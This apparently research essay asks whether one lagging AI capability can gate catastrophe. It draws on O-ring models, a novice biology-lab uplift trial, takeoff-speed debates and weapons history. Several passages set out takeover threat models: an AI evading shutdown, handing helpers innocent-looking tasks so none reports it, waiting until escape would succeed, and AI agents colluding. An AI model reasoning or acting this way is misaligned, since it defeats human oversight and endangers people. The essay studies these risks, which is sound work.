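| Sum, divided by five | 81.2% | 82% | 89.2% | 63% |

The gating argument works when abilities combine as a product or a minimum, but not when they combine as a sum. Which rule applies depends on the harm. Propaganda is partly a sum, because someone can make up for an unpersuasive message by sending it to more people. Making a virus is much closer to a product, because being excellent at growing cells does not make up for using the wrong DNA.

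In the last column, the product is under 10% although no single ability is especially weak, so a low overall success rate does not prove that a gate exists. Modest progress on all five abilities, from 63% to 80%, would raise the product to 33%.

Kremer assumes that mistakes in different tasks are independent, which is doubtful for AI because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If success at one step goes along with success at the rest, the chance of succeeding at every step is higher than the product of the individual chances, though it can never exceed the lowest of them. The difference is small when one ability is far behind, because the product is then 9.6% and the lowest chance is 10%. For five mediocre abilities at 63% each, the range runs from 9.9% to 63%.

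Improving the weak ability by one percentage point adds almost a full point to the overall chance, while the same improvement in a strong one adds about a tenth of a point. This is why, in Kremer's model, firms whose other workers are highly skilled bid the most for a skilled person to do the remaining job. A terrorist group or an AI system that had every ability but one would likewise have the strongest incentive to acquire the missing one.

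All these figures are for a single attempt. Someone who can make ten independent attempts, each with a 9.6% chance, succeeds at least once 64% of the time. Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can spot a faulty item and avoid wasting more effort on it. An attacker who can check each stage only has to repeat the weak step, which takes ten tries on average if it works 10% of the time. Retries help a hacker much more than an escaped AI system, because a single failure could expose the AI.

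### The laboratory trial

The strongest test of whether a missing skill holds people back comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

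Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions for the tasks, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models seem to have helped most with growing cells. 68.8% of participants with models succeeded at this, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. But only about one in fifteen of the internet group completed the whole sequence, so the bottleneck was elsewhere. As in Kremer's model, getting better at a step that most people can already do makes little difference to the overall success rate.

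The models may still have helped. Only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the trial, which included accurate pipetting and measuring RNA. They estimate that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a moderate reduction in success as well as more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is another reason for caution. Still, people with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

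Tests on a computer had suggested much larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. One natural explanation is that laboratory work also requires manual skill. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it.

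Manual skill turns out to be only part of the explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND. They followed the 77 people with models through the DNA task:

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Started the trial with access to models | 77 |
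| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 were bound to fail regardless of their laboratory skill, because their plan was wrong. Choosing the pieces of DNA requires no laboratory work, and the models often gave incorrect advice about it. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who got the plan right may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

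The barrier in this trial was therefore partly gaps in the models' knowledge, which a better model can fill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. The mid-2025 models also gave bad answers to poorly written questions, a serious problem for novices, who may not know what to ask.

Users can end up with wrong answers even when the model can produce the right ones. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with help from models scored 28% on a test of practical virology, while the latest models scored 55–61% on their own. The novices apparently didn't get many of the right answers from the models, or didn't believe them.

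So the trial is fairly weak evidence of what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Better models, more experienced users and software that connects models to laboratory equipment could increase the uplift. But participants also had an easier task than a real attacker would in some ways. They did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project.

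Laboratory trials of newer models are only starting. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's early work on such trials, along with a planning study. Novices in the study had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Reflection's Beam or another company's model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The evidence is weak because the sample was small, one result was a significant outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

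### More than one route

Even a real gate may block only one way of causing a catastrophe. Suppose ability $i$ reaches its threshold at time $t_i$. A route that requires several abilities opens when the last of them arrives, and the catastrophe becomes possible when the first route opens:

$$T = \min_{r}\ \max_{i \in r}\ t_i$$

A route $r$ is a set of abilities that is enough to cause the catastrophe. Suppose hacking arrives in year 1, research automation in year 2, persuasion in year 3 and self-replication in year 6. A route that needs all four becomes available in year 6. But if hacking and research automation are enough by themselves, the catastrophe is possible in year 2, and the late arrival of self-replication does not delay it.

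Yudkowsky lists several routes to the first critical try. An AI's weakness in science would block some of them but not the one that relies on manipulating people.

The gating argument still holds if all the routes share a requirement. For example, any system that takes power against people's wishes has to avoid being switched off, whether it begins with hacking or with persuasion. Staying in operation is therefore a more promising gate than skill in biology, which many routes don't require. But this reply depends on having thought of every route. A system could make itself so useful or so popular that people refused to switch it off, and it would then need no skill at hiding or copying itself.

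### Abilities from other people, tools and models

A model does not need an ability that somebody else can contribute. Shevlane and colleagues point out that the user might supply a missing skill, or that a model might outsource the work to other people or AI systems. *On Jaggedness* (2026) puts the idea into Kremer's model. If a group gives each task to whoever is better at it, its chance of success is

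$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(q_i^{\text{human}},\ q_i^{\text{AI}}\right)$$

The earlier model had four abilities at 99% and one at 10%. If it works with a team that has a 30% chance at each of the model's four strong tasks and an 80% chance at its weak one, they succeed together 77% of the time. Alone, the team succeeds 0.6% of the time and the model 9.6% of the time. The model's weakness barely matters because its weak task is the one the team does well.

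*On Jaggedness* is mainly about economic benefits and notes that some jobs are too messy to divide up like this. The formula also assumes that the group knows when to trust the model. Many novices in the laboratory trial did not, and they repeated the models' errors in their experiments. An expert would be more likely to notice a bad suggestion, so a jagged model may help experts a lot more than beginners.

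People can also acquire some of the missing skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on their team's laboratory experience at SecureBio to estimate how long this takes. They write that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure in order and on time, and years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. In their view, the simplest forms of biological misuse require only the basic skills. If so, lacking much of the expertise that separates a professor from a technician would not prevent someone from carrying them out. But most participants in the trial had not completed the core tasks after eight weeks, so someone who quickly learns the separate techniques may still be unable to make a virus.

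Others might buy the skills instead of learning them. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that people can outsource parts of laboratory work and use chatbots to help coordinate it. But experts told the Times that an attack would take significant expertise.

Machines can do some of the laboratory work too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. A user of such a laboratory could need much less practical skill. However, people built AutoDNA, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The published demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, without cells or animals, and do not show that a novice could use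 the system for anything dangerous.

The main counterargument, from Morris and colleagues, is that a very jagged system may be a specialist that cannot carry out a complex plan across several fields without people to fill the gaps. They think this arguably makes a loss of control less likely than with a system whose abilities are more even, partly because the people involved would probably watch it more closely.

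That reply works much better for autonomous action than for misuse. In misuse, the people involved may already want the harm to happen, so depending on them is no obstacle. A system acting on its own has to deceive, persuade or pay its helpers, and any of them might discover the plan. If it needs ten people and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the probability that nobody does is about 35%. The system could reduce this risk by giving each person a small, innocent-looking task, as a company might when it contracts out laboratory work. Its lack of laboratory skill would then matter less than its ability to manage and mislead people.

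Help from other AI systems is more worrying, because they may have no reason to report anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already helped one another in this way.

### Mass harm from a single ability

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an AI system can cause serious harm with narrow expertise in one dangerous field, without needing several abilities. It expects the first large-scale harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one such field and mediocre at everything else, and mentions biological weapons, large cyberattacks and radioactive "dirty bombs". According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers, in their own reports, and the risk teams at government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

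Much of this disagreement comes from counting either all the abilities a catastrophe requires or only those AI must supply. Transformer's biological example involves a motivated expert who uses a model with powerful biological capabilities. The attack also takes planning, laboratory work and a way to release the pathogen, but the expert supplies most of these, so the model has to supply only one ability.

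The risk of deliberate misuse depends on whether the model has the particular ability that the attacker lacks. As a sensible precaution, Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned.

The gating argument is stronger when the catastrophe is irrecoverable. Transformer accepts that loss of control depends on general AI. An engineered disease or an attack on power grids could kill a vast number of people and still leave survivors who could rebuild. To make recovery impossible, a system would have to overcome those survivors and their remaining defences, which probably takes a wider range of abilities. This is less certain for biology than for the other threats, because nobody knows how bad the worst possible pandemic could be.

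### Choosing the wrong abilities to watch

The trial also shows that even experts can misjudge where the bottlenecks are. Its designers expected about 19% of the novices in the internet group and 40% of those with models to complete the core sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the same groups, which was still far too optimistic.

They also misjudged which tasks would be hard. Growing cells is thought to depend on skills learned from a mentor, such as keeping everything sterile and judging the cells' health by eye, but novices did much better at it than expected. Many more of them failed to choose the right pieces of DNA, which is done on a computer. Relying on cell culture as the protective barrier would therefore have been a mistake.

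If a list of the abilities needed for a catastrophe includes an unnecessary one, a low score for that ability creates false reassurance. If the list leaves out a necessary ability, an AI's weakness in it may make people safer than they realise, but they will not notice when that weakness disappears. Shevlane and colleagues describe their list as incomplete and deliberately omit generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, although a weakness in one of those could also stop an attack.

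One remedy is to test the whole task instead of each ability on the list. AISI's 32-step network attack does this for hacking, and the laboratory trial comes close to doing it for biology. Such tests show where people or models get stuck, so nobody has to know in advance which step will stop them. But researchers can test the most dangerous tasks only through safe substitutes, and a world takeover has no convincing small-scale version. For takeover, Morris and colleagues suggest also watching whether a model's weakest general abilities are improving, since improvement may show that it is becoming able to carry out complex plans.

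### When a lagging ability really gates

A lagging ability holds back a catastrophe only if every workable route needs it and nobody else can supply it without a serious risk of exposing the plan. The ability must also be so weak that even repeated attempts have no real chance of success, or else each failure must be bad enough to prevent another try. These conditions are hard to meet, and whether they are met depends as much on who is attempting the harm as on the model.

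Gaps in what AI models can do hardly hinder a criminal using them to break into computers, because the criminal can rent servers, choose targets and keep trying. In biology, laboratory skill seems to have been a real obstacle for novices in 2025, although bad advice from the models was part of that obstacle, and newer models give better advice. Laboratory skill is not an obstacle for a trained group with its own laboratory.

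The lack of a single ability is most likely to prevent a catastrophe when an AI system acts alone and has to survive people's attempts to shut it down. Criminals don't need this survival ability, so they are unlikely to develop it, and a failed escape would alert the system's opponents. Even then, one sympathetic person with enough computers could host a system that couldn't survive on its own.

The need for physical work would be an even stronger constraint on a system that wanted to outlast humanity. While people are alive, it can hire or deceive them to run power stations and replace broken chips. Before killing everyone, it would need machines that could maintain the whole supply chain. This constraint would not stop a system or person that does not care whether the computers keep running afterwards.

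## The last missing ability and sudden jumps

The lack of a gating capability can hold back a catastrophe for years while the other necessary abilities keep improving. By the time the missing capability arrives, the others may be very strong. People who worry about AI takeover disagree about whether this dangerous combination would emerge suddenly or gradually, with plenty of warning. Much of their recent argument is about a story in a book.

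### The Sable story

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humanity, would kill everyone if a company built it with anything like current methods. The book includes a story in which an AI called Sable takes over by combining its abilities to escape its developer, persuade people, design viruses and do AI research. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the AI in Context retelling* quotes a passage from the book in which Sable's developer uses an untried training method, so nobody knows what Sable will be able to do until training ends.

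The philosopher Will MacAskill objected that the book skips the most important period. "Sudden, sharp, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely," he wrote in a review that *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively fast.) He expects AI of roughly human ability to arrive before anything much stronger. These systems could do a lot of alignment research, and studying them would show what the first superintelligences would be like. People could then use each generation to help align or control the next, instead of going straight from today's models to a superintelligence.

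MacAskill thinks gradual progress can be fast. In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years' worth of progress in one year. He also gives a 10–20% chance to a much larger explosion. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* makes a similar objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that even fairly fast progress would give people more than one chance to align a superintelligence, as long as the progress was continuous.

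Defenders of the book reply that its argument doesn't need a leap. Bensinger, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that Sable stops improving at around human level for much of the story. Sable does surprisingly well on new problems during a single 16-hour run, but Bensinger says Yudkowsky and Soares based this on o3, an OpenAI model that had recently done the same on a set of visual puzzles. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that a mild jump in the example does not mean the argument relies on one.

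### How gradual progress can bring sudden danger

Bensinger imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but one day it is big enough to overthrow him. By then, the ruler has only tested a general who was too weak to try. Bensinger concludes that power may not rise smoothly even when ability does.

Other defenders of the book apply this to separate abilities. Their example is programming in 2025, when Claude models went from somewhat useful to changing how many programmers work in only nine months, although the underlying skill had been rising steadily. If hacking, persuasion, virus design and AI research each become reliable this quickly, a single new model could supply the last missing ability.

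We can use METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly an ability goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. On METR's assumption about how the odds of failure grow with task length, a model's horizon must double about 7.4 times for its success rate on a given task to rise from 10% to 90%. At four months per doubling, that takes about two and a half years. Chess programs, which improved by roughly 50 Elo rating points a year, would need about 15 years to go from scoring 10% against a particular grandmaster to scoring 90%.

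Some tests of dangerous abilities have shown much faster changes. In Palisade's self-copying experiment, Claude models went from usually failing to usually succeeding in less than a year, and OpenAI's models improved even more on AISI's hardest simulated network in a single generation. Real targets vary more than these simplified environments, so improvement against them should be more gradual. Even so, these results support the claim that an ability can become reliable within one or two generations of models.

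### Uneven skills and the growing backlog

The idea that the slowest skill to develop can cause a jump is older than the book. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls it the "uneven skills" argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever a person can.) To replace a person at a job, a machine has to be good enough at every part of it. By the time it is good enough at the part it does worst, it may be far better than people at the others. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to drive everywhere, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could then improve abruptly when the cars became common, even if they had been getting better at noticing bicycles for years.

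The same could happen with a catastrophe that needs several abilities. Suppose that all but one are ready, that the last arrives after a delay of $D$, and that the others double in strength every $T$. By the time the last one arrives, each of the others has grown by a factor of

$$2^{D/T}$$

If they double every year, a three-year delay leaves each of them eight times stronger.

| Delay | Growth if abilities double every year | Growth if they double every four months |
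|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 8 times |
| 3 years | 8 times | 512 times |
| 5 years | 32 times | 32,768 times |

If "strength" means time horizon, models that could do 10-hour tasks at the start of the three years could do 80-hour tasks by the end in the slower case, and 5,120-hour tasks, about two and a half years of full-time work, in the faster case. The larger figures are only illustrations, because exponential growth may not last that long. Some abilities may also have a ceiling. For instance, once a system can break into nearly everything it tries to, more hacking skill adds little.

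A longer delay therefore gives people more time to prepare but also makes the jump larger. Whether it helps them depends on how fast their defences improve. If defences double every 18 months while the other abilities double every year, then after three years the defences are four times stronger but the abilities are eight times stronger, so people are worse off despite their work. If defences instead double every eight months, they become about 23 times stronger in that time, and the delay helps a lot.

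Faster AI research would make this trade-off worse. If it sped up every ability equally, by the three to five times that MacAskill expects, the other abilities would still double the same number of times before the last one arrived. The jump would be as large as before, but a three-year wait would shrink to between seven and 12 months.

### When people fill the gap

AI Impacts is not convinced that uneven skills cause large jumps. If they did, large jumps should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, but such replacements are common and large jumps in technology are rare. The argument for jumps also depends on a machine having to replace a person all at once. People usually start using a new technology alongside their own work, even if the arrangement is clumsy. A car that can't drive itself can still warn its driver about a bicycle, so some of the improvement in bicycle safety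 comes before cars drive themselves.

AI Impacts discusses a related argument about measures that start at zero. The harm that AI can do without human help might stay at zero until the last missing ability arrives, then jump to something terrible. AI Impacts doubts that such a jump matters much unless a broader measure jumps too, which here would be the harm that people and AI can do together. If people have been supplying the missing ability, that combined harm has been growing for years, and the last ability adds less to it than to the harm AI can do alone.

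Paul Christiano makes a similar case for gradual progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as the successor to Robin Hanson, an earlier defender of this view. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first. That version would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. He expects AI that can produce 50% economic growth to arrive before AI that can produce 100%, probably by years (quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*).

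His reasoning also suggests that full automation need not cause a sudden jump in speed. Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days, and AI learns to do 99 days' worth of it almost instantly. The project now takes one day, because people still have to do the rest. AI will probably learn to do that last part slowly or badly before learning to do it well. As long as AI needs 20 days, or even two, people will keep doing it themselves. They will hand it over when AI needs slightly less than a day, and the project will then get only slightly faster. After that, human speed no longer limits the work, so progress may become much quicker, but only as the AI improves.

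The example assumes that AI improves in small steps. If one model needs 20 days for the last part and the next needs ten minutes, the project suddenly becomes over a hundred times faster. Bensinger also notes that Christiano has never ruled out a fast takeoff. In 2018 Christiano gave it a 30% probability. In 2022 he said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he later lost that bet.

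People are also much less likely to supply an ability that an AI lacks in a takeover than in a research project, because an AI plotting against its developer risks exposure whenever it seeks help. People may therefore use the AI's other abilities every day for years without ever seeing them combined in a takeover attempt.

### Failures along the way

Developers may get some warning of the last ability if systems try to use it before they are good at it. A system with a 10% chance of escaping will probably fail, and its developer may catch it. The developer could then study what it did, and governments would have a reason to act before a better system is built.

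That only works if the system tries while the odds are bad. Bensinger's general might wait, asking himself each day whether a coup would succeed yet. To wait, he must judge his chances well, hide his intentions, and expect that nobody will replace him first. A developer that often retrains or replaces its models gives them less reason to wait. With many systems from different companies, the least patient would probably act first, and its attempt would alert people to the rest. Misuse should be even more visible, since criminals want results now and often accept a high rate of failure.

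Mowshowitz thinks people are already getting many clear warnings and ignoring them, and that they will still get only one chance to align a superintelligence. Bensinger likewise expects companies to patch each problem with little effort and carry on until the next one. If they are right, even many visible failures will do little to make the last step safer.

### What separate abilities can teach

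Before the last ability arrives, researchers can study the others alone and together. If four of five abilities have arrived, they can study 15 sets, counting each ability by itself. The fifth adds 16 more at once, including the set of all five. Researchers can learn how a model hacks, how it persuades, and how it uses persuasion to get a password, but they can't yet observe how its behaviour changes once it can also survive outside its developer's computers.

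This gap matters if some problems appear only when a system could succeed. Yudkowsky compares AI to a dragon growing up in a city. He thinks it matters little whether the dragon matures in a day or in ten years, because its owners must still use their experience with a harmless baby to stay safe around an adult that can burn the city down. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher replying in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, accepts that the two situations differ but asks which important problems would stay hidden in weaker models, even if people looked hard for them.

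Shlegeris also separates the point where AI starts plotting from the point where a plot could work. If plotting starts much earlier, researchers can study it in systems too weak to win and test ways of preventing it. If it starts much later, people will have very capable systems that aren't plotting and can help them. The dangerous case is when both happen at about the same time. If plotting requires only abilities that AI already has, a late gating capability makes that case less likely, because the system may start plotting years before it can succeed.

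Yudkowsky's answer is that too many things change at once. In his example, two dozen things differ between a system whose failures people can survive and one whose failures they can't. Twelve have shown up earlier, researchers have imagined and tested another six, and the last six come as a surprise. He supposes that two-thirds of people's solutions still work after the surprises, which he considers too few.

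Whether two-thirds is enough depends on how many of the safeguards have to survive. Suppose there are three, each with an independent two-thirds chance of surviving. People are safe 30% of the time if all three have to survive, and 96% of the time if any one is enough. Real safeguards are probably somewhere in between, because a system smart enough to defeat the first may well defeat the others. Studying abilities separately helps most when it leads to safeguards that work for different reasons, such as limits on what a model can access and separate software that monitors its actions.

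### Years with human-level AI

If the last ability is delayed, the world will also have changed by the time it arrives. *Continuity Assumptions* describes the view that AI systems are either too weak to kill people or solve alignment, or strong enough to do both. MacAskill's objection depends on there being systems in between that are useful enough to help but not strong enough to take over.

There is some evidence that AI will spend a period at intermediate levels of ability before it becomes strongly superhuman. Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass quickly from the ability of a village idiot to that of Einstein. Jeffrey Ladish, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says this view was understandable at the time but has turned out to be quite wrong. Ladish thinks people may be able to use AI from this period for alignment research. Mowshowitz considers this a major source of hope, although he expects the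 period to last years rather than decades.

Bensinger expects almost no alignment progress from such systems. He thinks they will be as stumped as people are, mislead people by mistake, produce nothing useful, or work against people on purpose. MacAskill replies that the book's conclusion requires Yudkowsky and Soares to be confident that all this extra work will be insufficient, not just that it might be, and he sees no argument for that. Human-level systems could also be useful without solving alignment. They might find software flaws before an attacker does or monitor a stronger model, and people can check that kind of work more easily than a theory of alignment.

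However, the same years would make the world easier to take over in some ways. If companies use AI for most of their work, a stronger system may start with access to the money, software and laboratories that Sable had to fight for. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* adds that if AI changes society a great deal before it becomes superhuman, policies designed today may no longer fit by the time they matter. Several years of human-level AI therefore make the outcome harder to predict, and how much they help depends on whether people's use of the systems for defence outweighs their growing dependence on them.

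### Jump or slope

This disagreement depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is how fast the last ability goes from rarely working to usually working, compared with how fast people can respond. If the change takes two and a half years, as the time-horizon estimate suggests, people have time to see failures and act on them, but they may have almost no time if it takes one model release, as it did on AISI's network.

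The other factor is how well people can stand in for the missing ability beforehand. Trained biologists can already do laboratory work that a model cannot, so automated laboratories would probably extend a danger that has been growing for some time. But few people would knowingly help a system survive its developer's attempts to shut it down. If that ability came last and improved quickly, an escaped system could gain the use of strong hacking and persuasion all at once. To find out which path the world is on, researchers could measure how much each new model improves at surviving shutdown attempts, even while its success rate is still close to zero.

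## Weapons and technologies that waited for a missing component

Several important weapons were delayed by one missing part when the others were ready or nearly ready. Their histories give some idea of how long such a delay can last, how much capability jumps when the part arrives, and whether rivals use the time to prepare.

### The intercontinental ballistic missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) carries a nuclear warhead above the atmosphere and drops it on a target about 8,000 kilometres away. It needs a powerful rocket, a warhead light enough to lift, guidance that brings the warhead close to its target, and a re-entry vehicle, the casing that stops the warhead from burning up on the way down.

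Early versions of the intercontinental ballistic missile's rocket and warhead existed in 1945. Germany had built the V-2, which could carry a one-tonne warhead 320 kilometres, and the United States had dropped atomic bombs on Japan. Some American officers began thinking about combining the two within hours of the Hiroshima bombing, according to *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011). But early atomic bombs were heavy, and they were too weak to destroy a target if the missile landed far from it. The Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)* reports that the first design for the American Atlas missile was 160 feet tall and needed five or seven large engines.

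The thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb, which the United States first tested in November 1952, promised to solve both problems by producing a much bigger explosion from a lighter warhead. A month later, an expert committee advised the air force to plan for a 3,000-pound payload and to accept a miss of up to a mile. According to Time's *Missiles Away*, physicists' forecasts of lighter warheads had made even that accuracy unnecessary by early 1954.

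Guidance had improved less than people hoped. In January 1954, K. T. Keller, the former head of the American missile effort, complained of slow progress on guidance for two other long-range missiles. But the better warhead had lowered the accuracy that an ICBM needed. A forecast that assumed guidance had to meet the original requirement would have put the missile's arrival too late.

The official schedules were also too slow. The 1952 committee thought a prototype would be ready in 1962 at the earliest, and a 1953 plan aimed for a working weapon by 1965. In March 1954 the air force made the ICBM a high priority. Atlas flew in 1957 and entered service in 1959, six years ahead of the 1953 plan.

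The Soviet Union built a bigger rocket instead of waiting for a lighter warhead. Its engineers designed the R-7 missile for a warhead of 5.5 to 6 tons, according to Wikipedia's *R-7 Semyorka*. The R-7 flew across the country in August and September 1957, but The Space Review reports that the container for the dummy warhead broke up both times. According to RussianSpaceWeb, none reached its target area intact until March 1958. By then American engineers had recovered a nose cone from a shorter-range missile, and Popular Science's *Eisenhower’s Meeting with a Missile Nose Cone* recounts how President Eisenhower showed it on television in 1957. Warhead weight had held back the Americans, while re-entry was the last obstacle for the Soviets. Because rivals can be missing different components, a country that judges its rival's progress by its own difficulties may be surprised.

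Before ICBMs were ready, both sides prepared to defend against bombers. In the early 1950s, the top American missile priority was shooting down Soviet bombers, and these defences could not stop a ballistic missile. Gainor adds that the prospect of similar Soviet defences strengthened the case for ICBMs, because American bombers would be less likely to get through.

Historians disagree about how much of the delay was technical. In a 1976 book, Edmund Beard argued that the air force's attachment to bombers delayed a missile the United States could have built considerably earlier. Gainor accepts that air force headquarters dragged its feet after 1951, but thinks weak bombs and difficult engineering mattered more. The timing supports Gainor, since the programme sped up soon after the hydrogen bomb. But a schedule that could be shortened by six years must have depended partly on money and priorities,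 which fits Beard's argument.

### Tanks and the campaign of 1940

Britain first used tanks in 1916, and at the Battle of Cambrai in late 1917 they opened a large gap in the German lines. However, the National WWII Museum's *The Rise of the Panzer Division* explains that the tanks had a top speed of four to five miles per hour and often broke down, so they could not yet win a war.

Faster tanks also needed a way to coordinate with one another and with the infantry, artillery and aircraft around them. British voice radio in tanks peaked in 1931–34 and then stagnated until 1940, according to Clark's *Radio to Free Europe* (1998). Germany gave its armoured divisions their own manual in June 1938, but according to the history site Weapons and Warfare, they had not yet formed the closely integrated groups of tanks and other troops that fought later in the war.

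The German army first tried its methods in the invasion of Poland in September 1939. It retrained intensively over the winter, grouped its armour into larger corps and attacked France on 10 May 1940. Sixteen days later, Britain began evacuating its troops from Dunkirk, and France held out for only another month.

Doctrine, meaning an agreed way of fighting, matured last, together with the training to carry it out. This came 24 years after the first tanks but less than ten after British tank radio reached its high point. The combination worked even though air support was still immature and every army had trouble coordinating it during the war.

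Britain had new ideas too, but Kuo (2021) describes how its armoured brigades, made up almost entirely of tanks, did badly in battle. German and British forces had many of the same components, so a list of equipment would not have shown which army could use them together.

The Allies had some warning. British and French officers had discussed similar ideas between the wars, and the Allies saw Germany's methods in Poland eight months before the attack on France, but they barely used that time to prepare. After 1940 most armies moved to a more balanced mix of tanks, infantry and artillery, and Germany's advantage lasted only until about 1941.

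### Radar and the telephone

British air defence had a much shorter wait. In February 1935, British scientists first showed that radio waves could detect an aircraft. World History Encyclopedia's *Dowding System* says the main radar towers could eventually detect aircraft 60 to 100 miles away. A bomber flying at 200 miles per hour covers that distance in 18 to 30 minutes, so the warning was useful only if it reached the fighters quickly.

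By the summer of 1940, Britain had 20 of these stations and 30 more to detect low-flying aircraft. Underground telephone lines carried their reports to the headquarters of Fighter Command, the part of the air force that defended Britain. RUSI's *Force Integration in 1940* credits Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding with linking radar and other sources of information to the people who directed the fighters.

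The process took about five years, partly because Britain developed the network alongside the radar and held rehearsals, including a large exercise in August 1939. Britain also expected the enemy to adapt, so it built 24 mobile radar units to replace any stations that bombers destroyed. When one organisation knows what combination it wants, the parts can arrive close together. A missing component can also hold back the defence instead of the attack, as it did here.

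### Accurate bombs and powerful bombs

Early in the Vietnam War, the US Air Force had no non-nuclear weapon that was both accurate and powerful enough to destroy the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam. In April 1965 it attacked the bridge with radio-guided missiles, but their 250-pound warheads were too light to do much damage, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Getting Closer*. Ordinary bombs were not accurate enough. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 11 aircraft had been lost in 871 flights against the bridge by 1972, and the bridge was still standing.

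Laser guidance supplied the missing combination. A crew marked the target with a laser, and a kit attached to a heavy bomb steered it towards the reflected light. CSBA, a defence think tank, dates a laser-guided strike on the bridge to 13 May 1972, seven years after the missiles failed. German guided bombs had already hit ships in the Second World War.

Precision bombing took another 19 years to show its full effect. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *USAF Target Designators and Precision Guided Munitions* describes how the United States improved the guidance kits and added new targeting systems. In the Gulf War of 1991, F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets with 1,651 of the 2,065 bombs they dropped, or 80%. They averaged 1.4 successful strikes per flight, compared with at most 0.001 for an American B-17 bomber in the Second World War.

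The results looked sudden to people who had not followed the technology. Australian Aviation's *Precision Guided Munitions* pointed out a year later that most of the weapons had long been in service and that some had forerunners in Vietnam. Iraq therefore had years of notice. It kept its aircraft in hardened shelters, but laser-guided bombs damaged those too. Other countries later bought or built similar weapons, and The Economist's *Smart bombs have gone global* (2021) discusses research on how they spread.

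### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is a counterexample because its biological weapons programme never succeeded, despite the cult's money and trained scientists. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) examined the cult's weapons work and its difficulties. They interviewed key members extensively, including some on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

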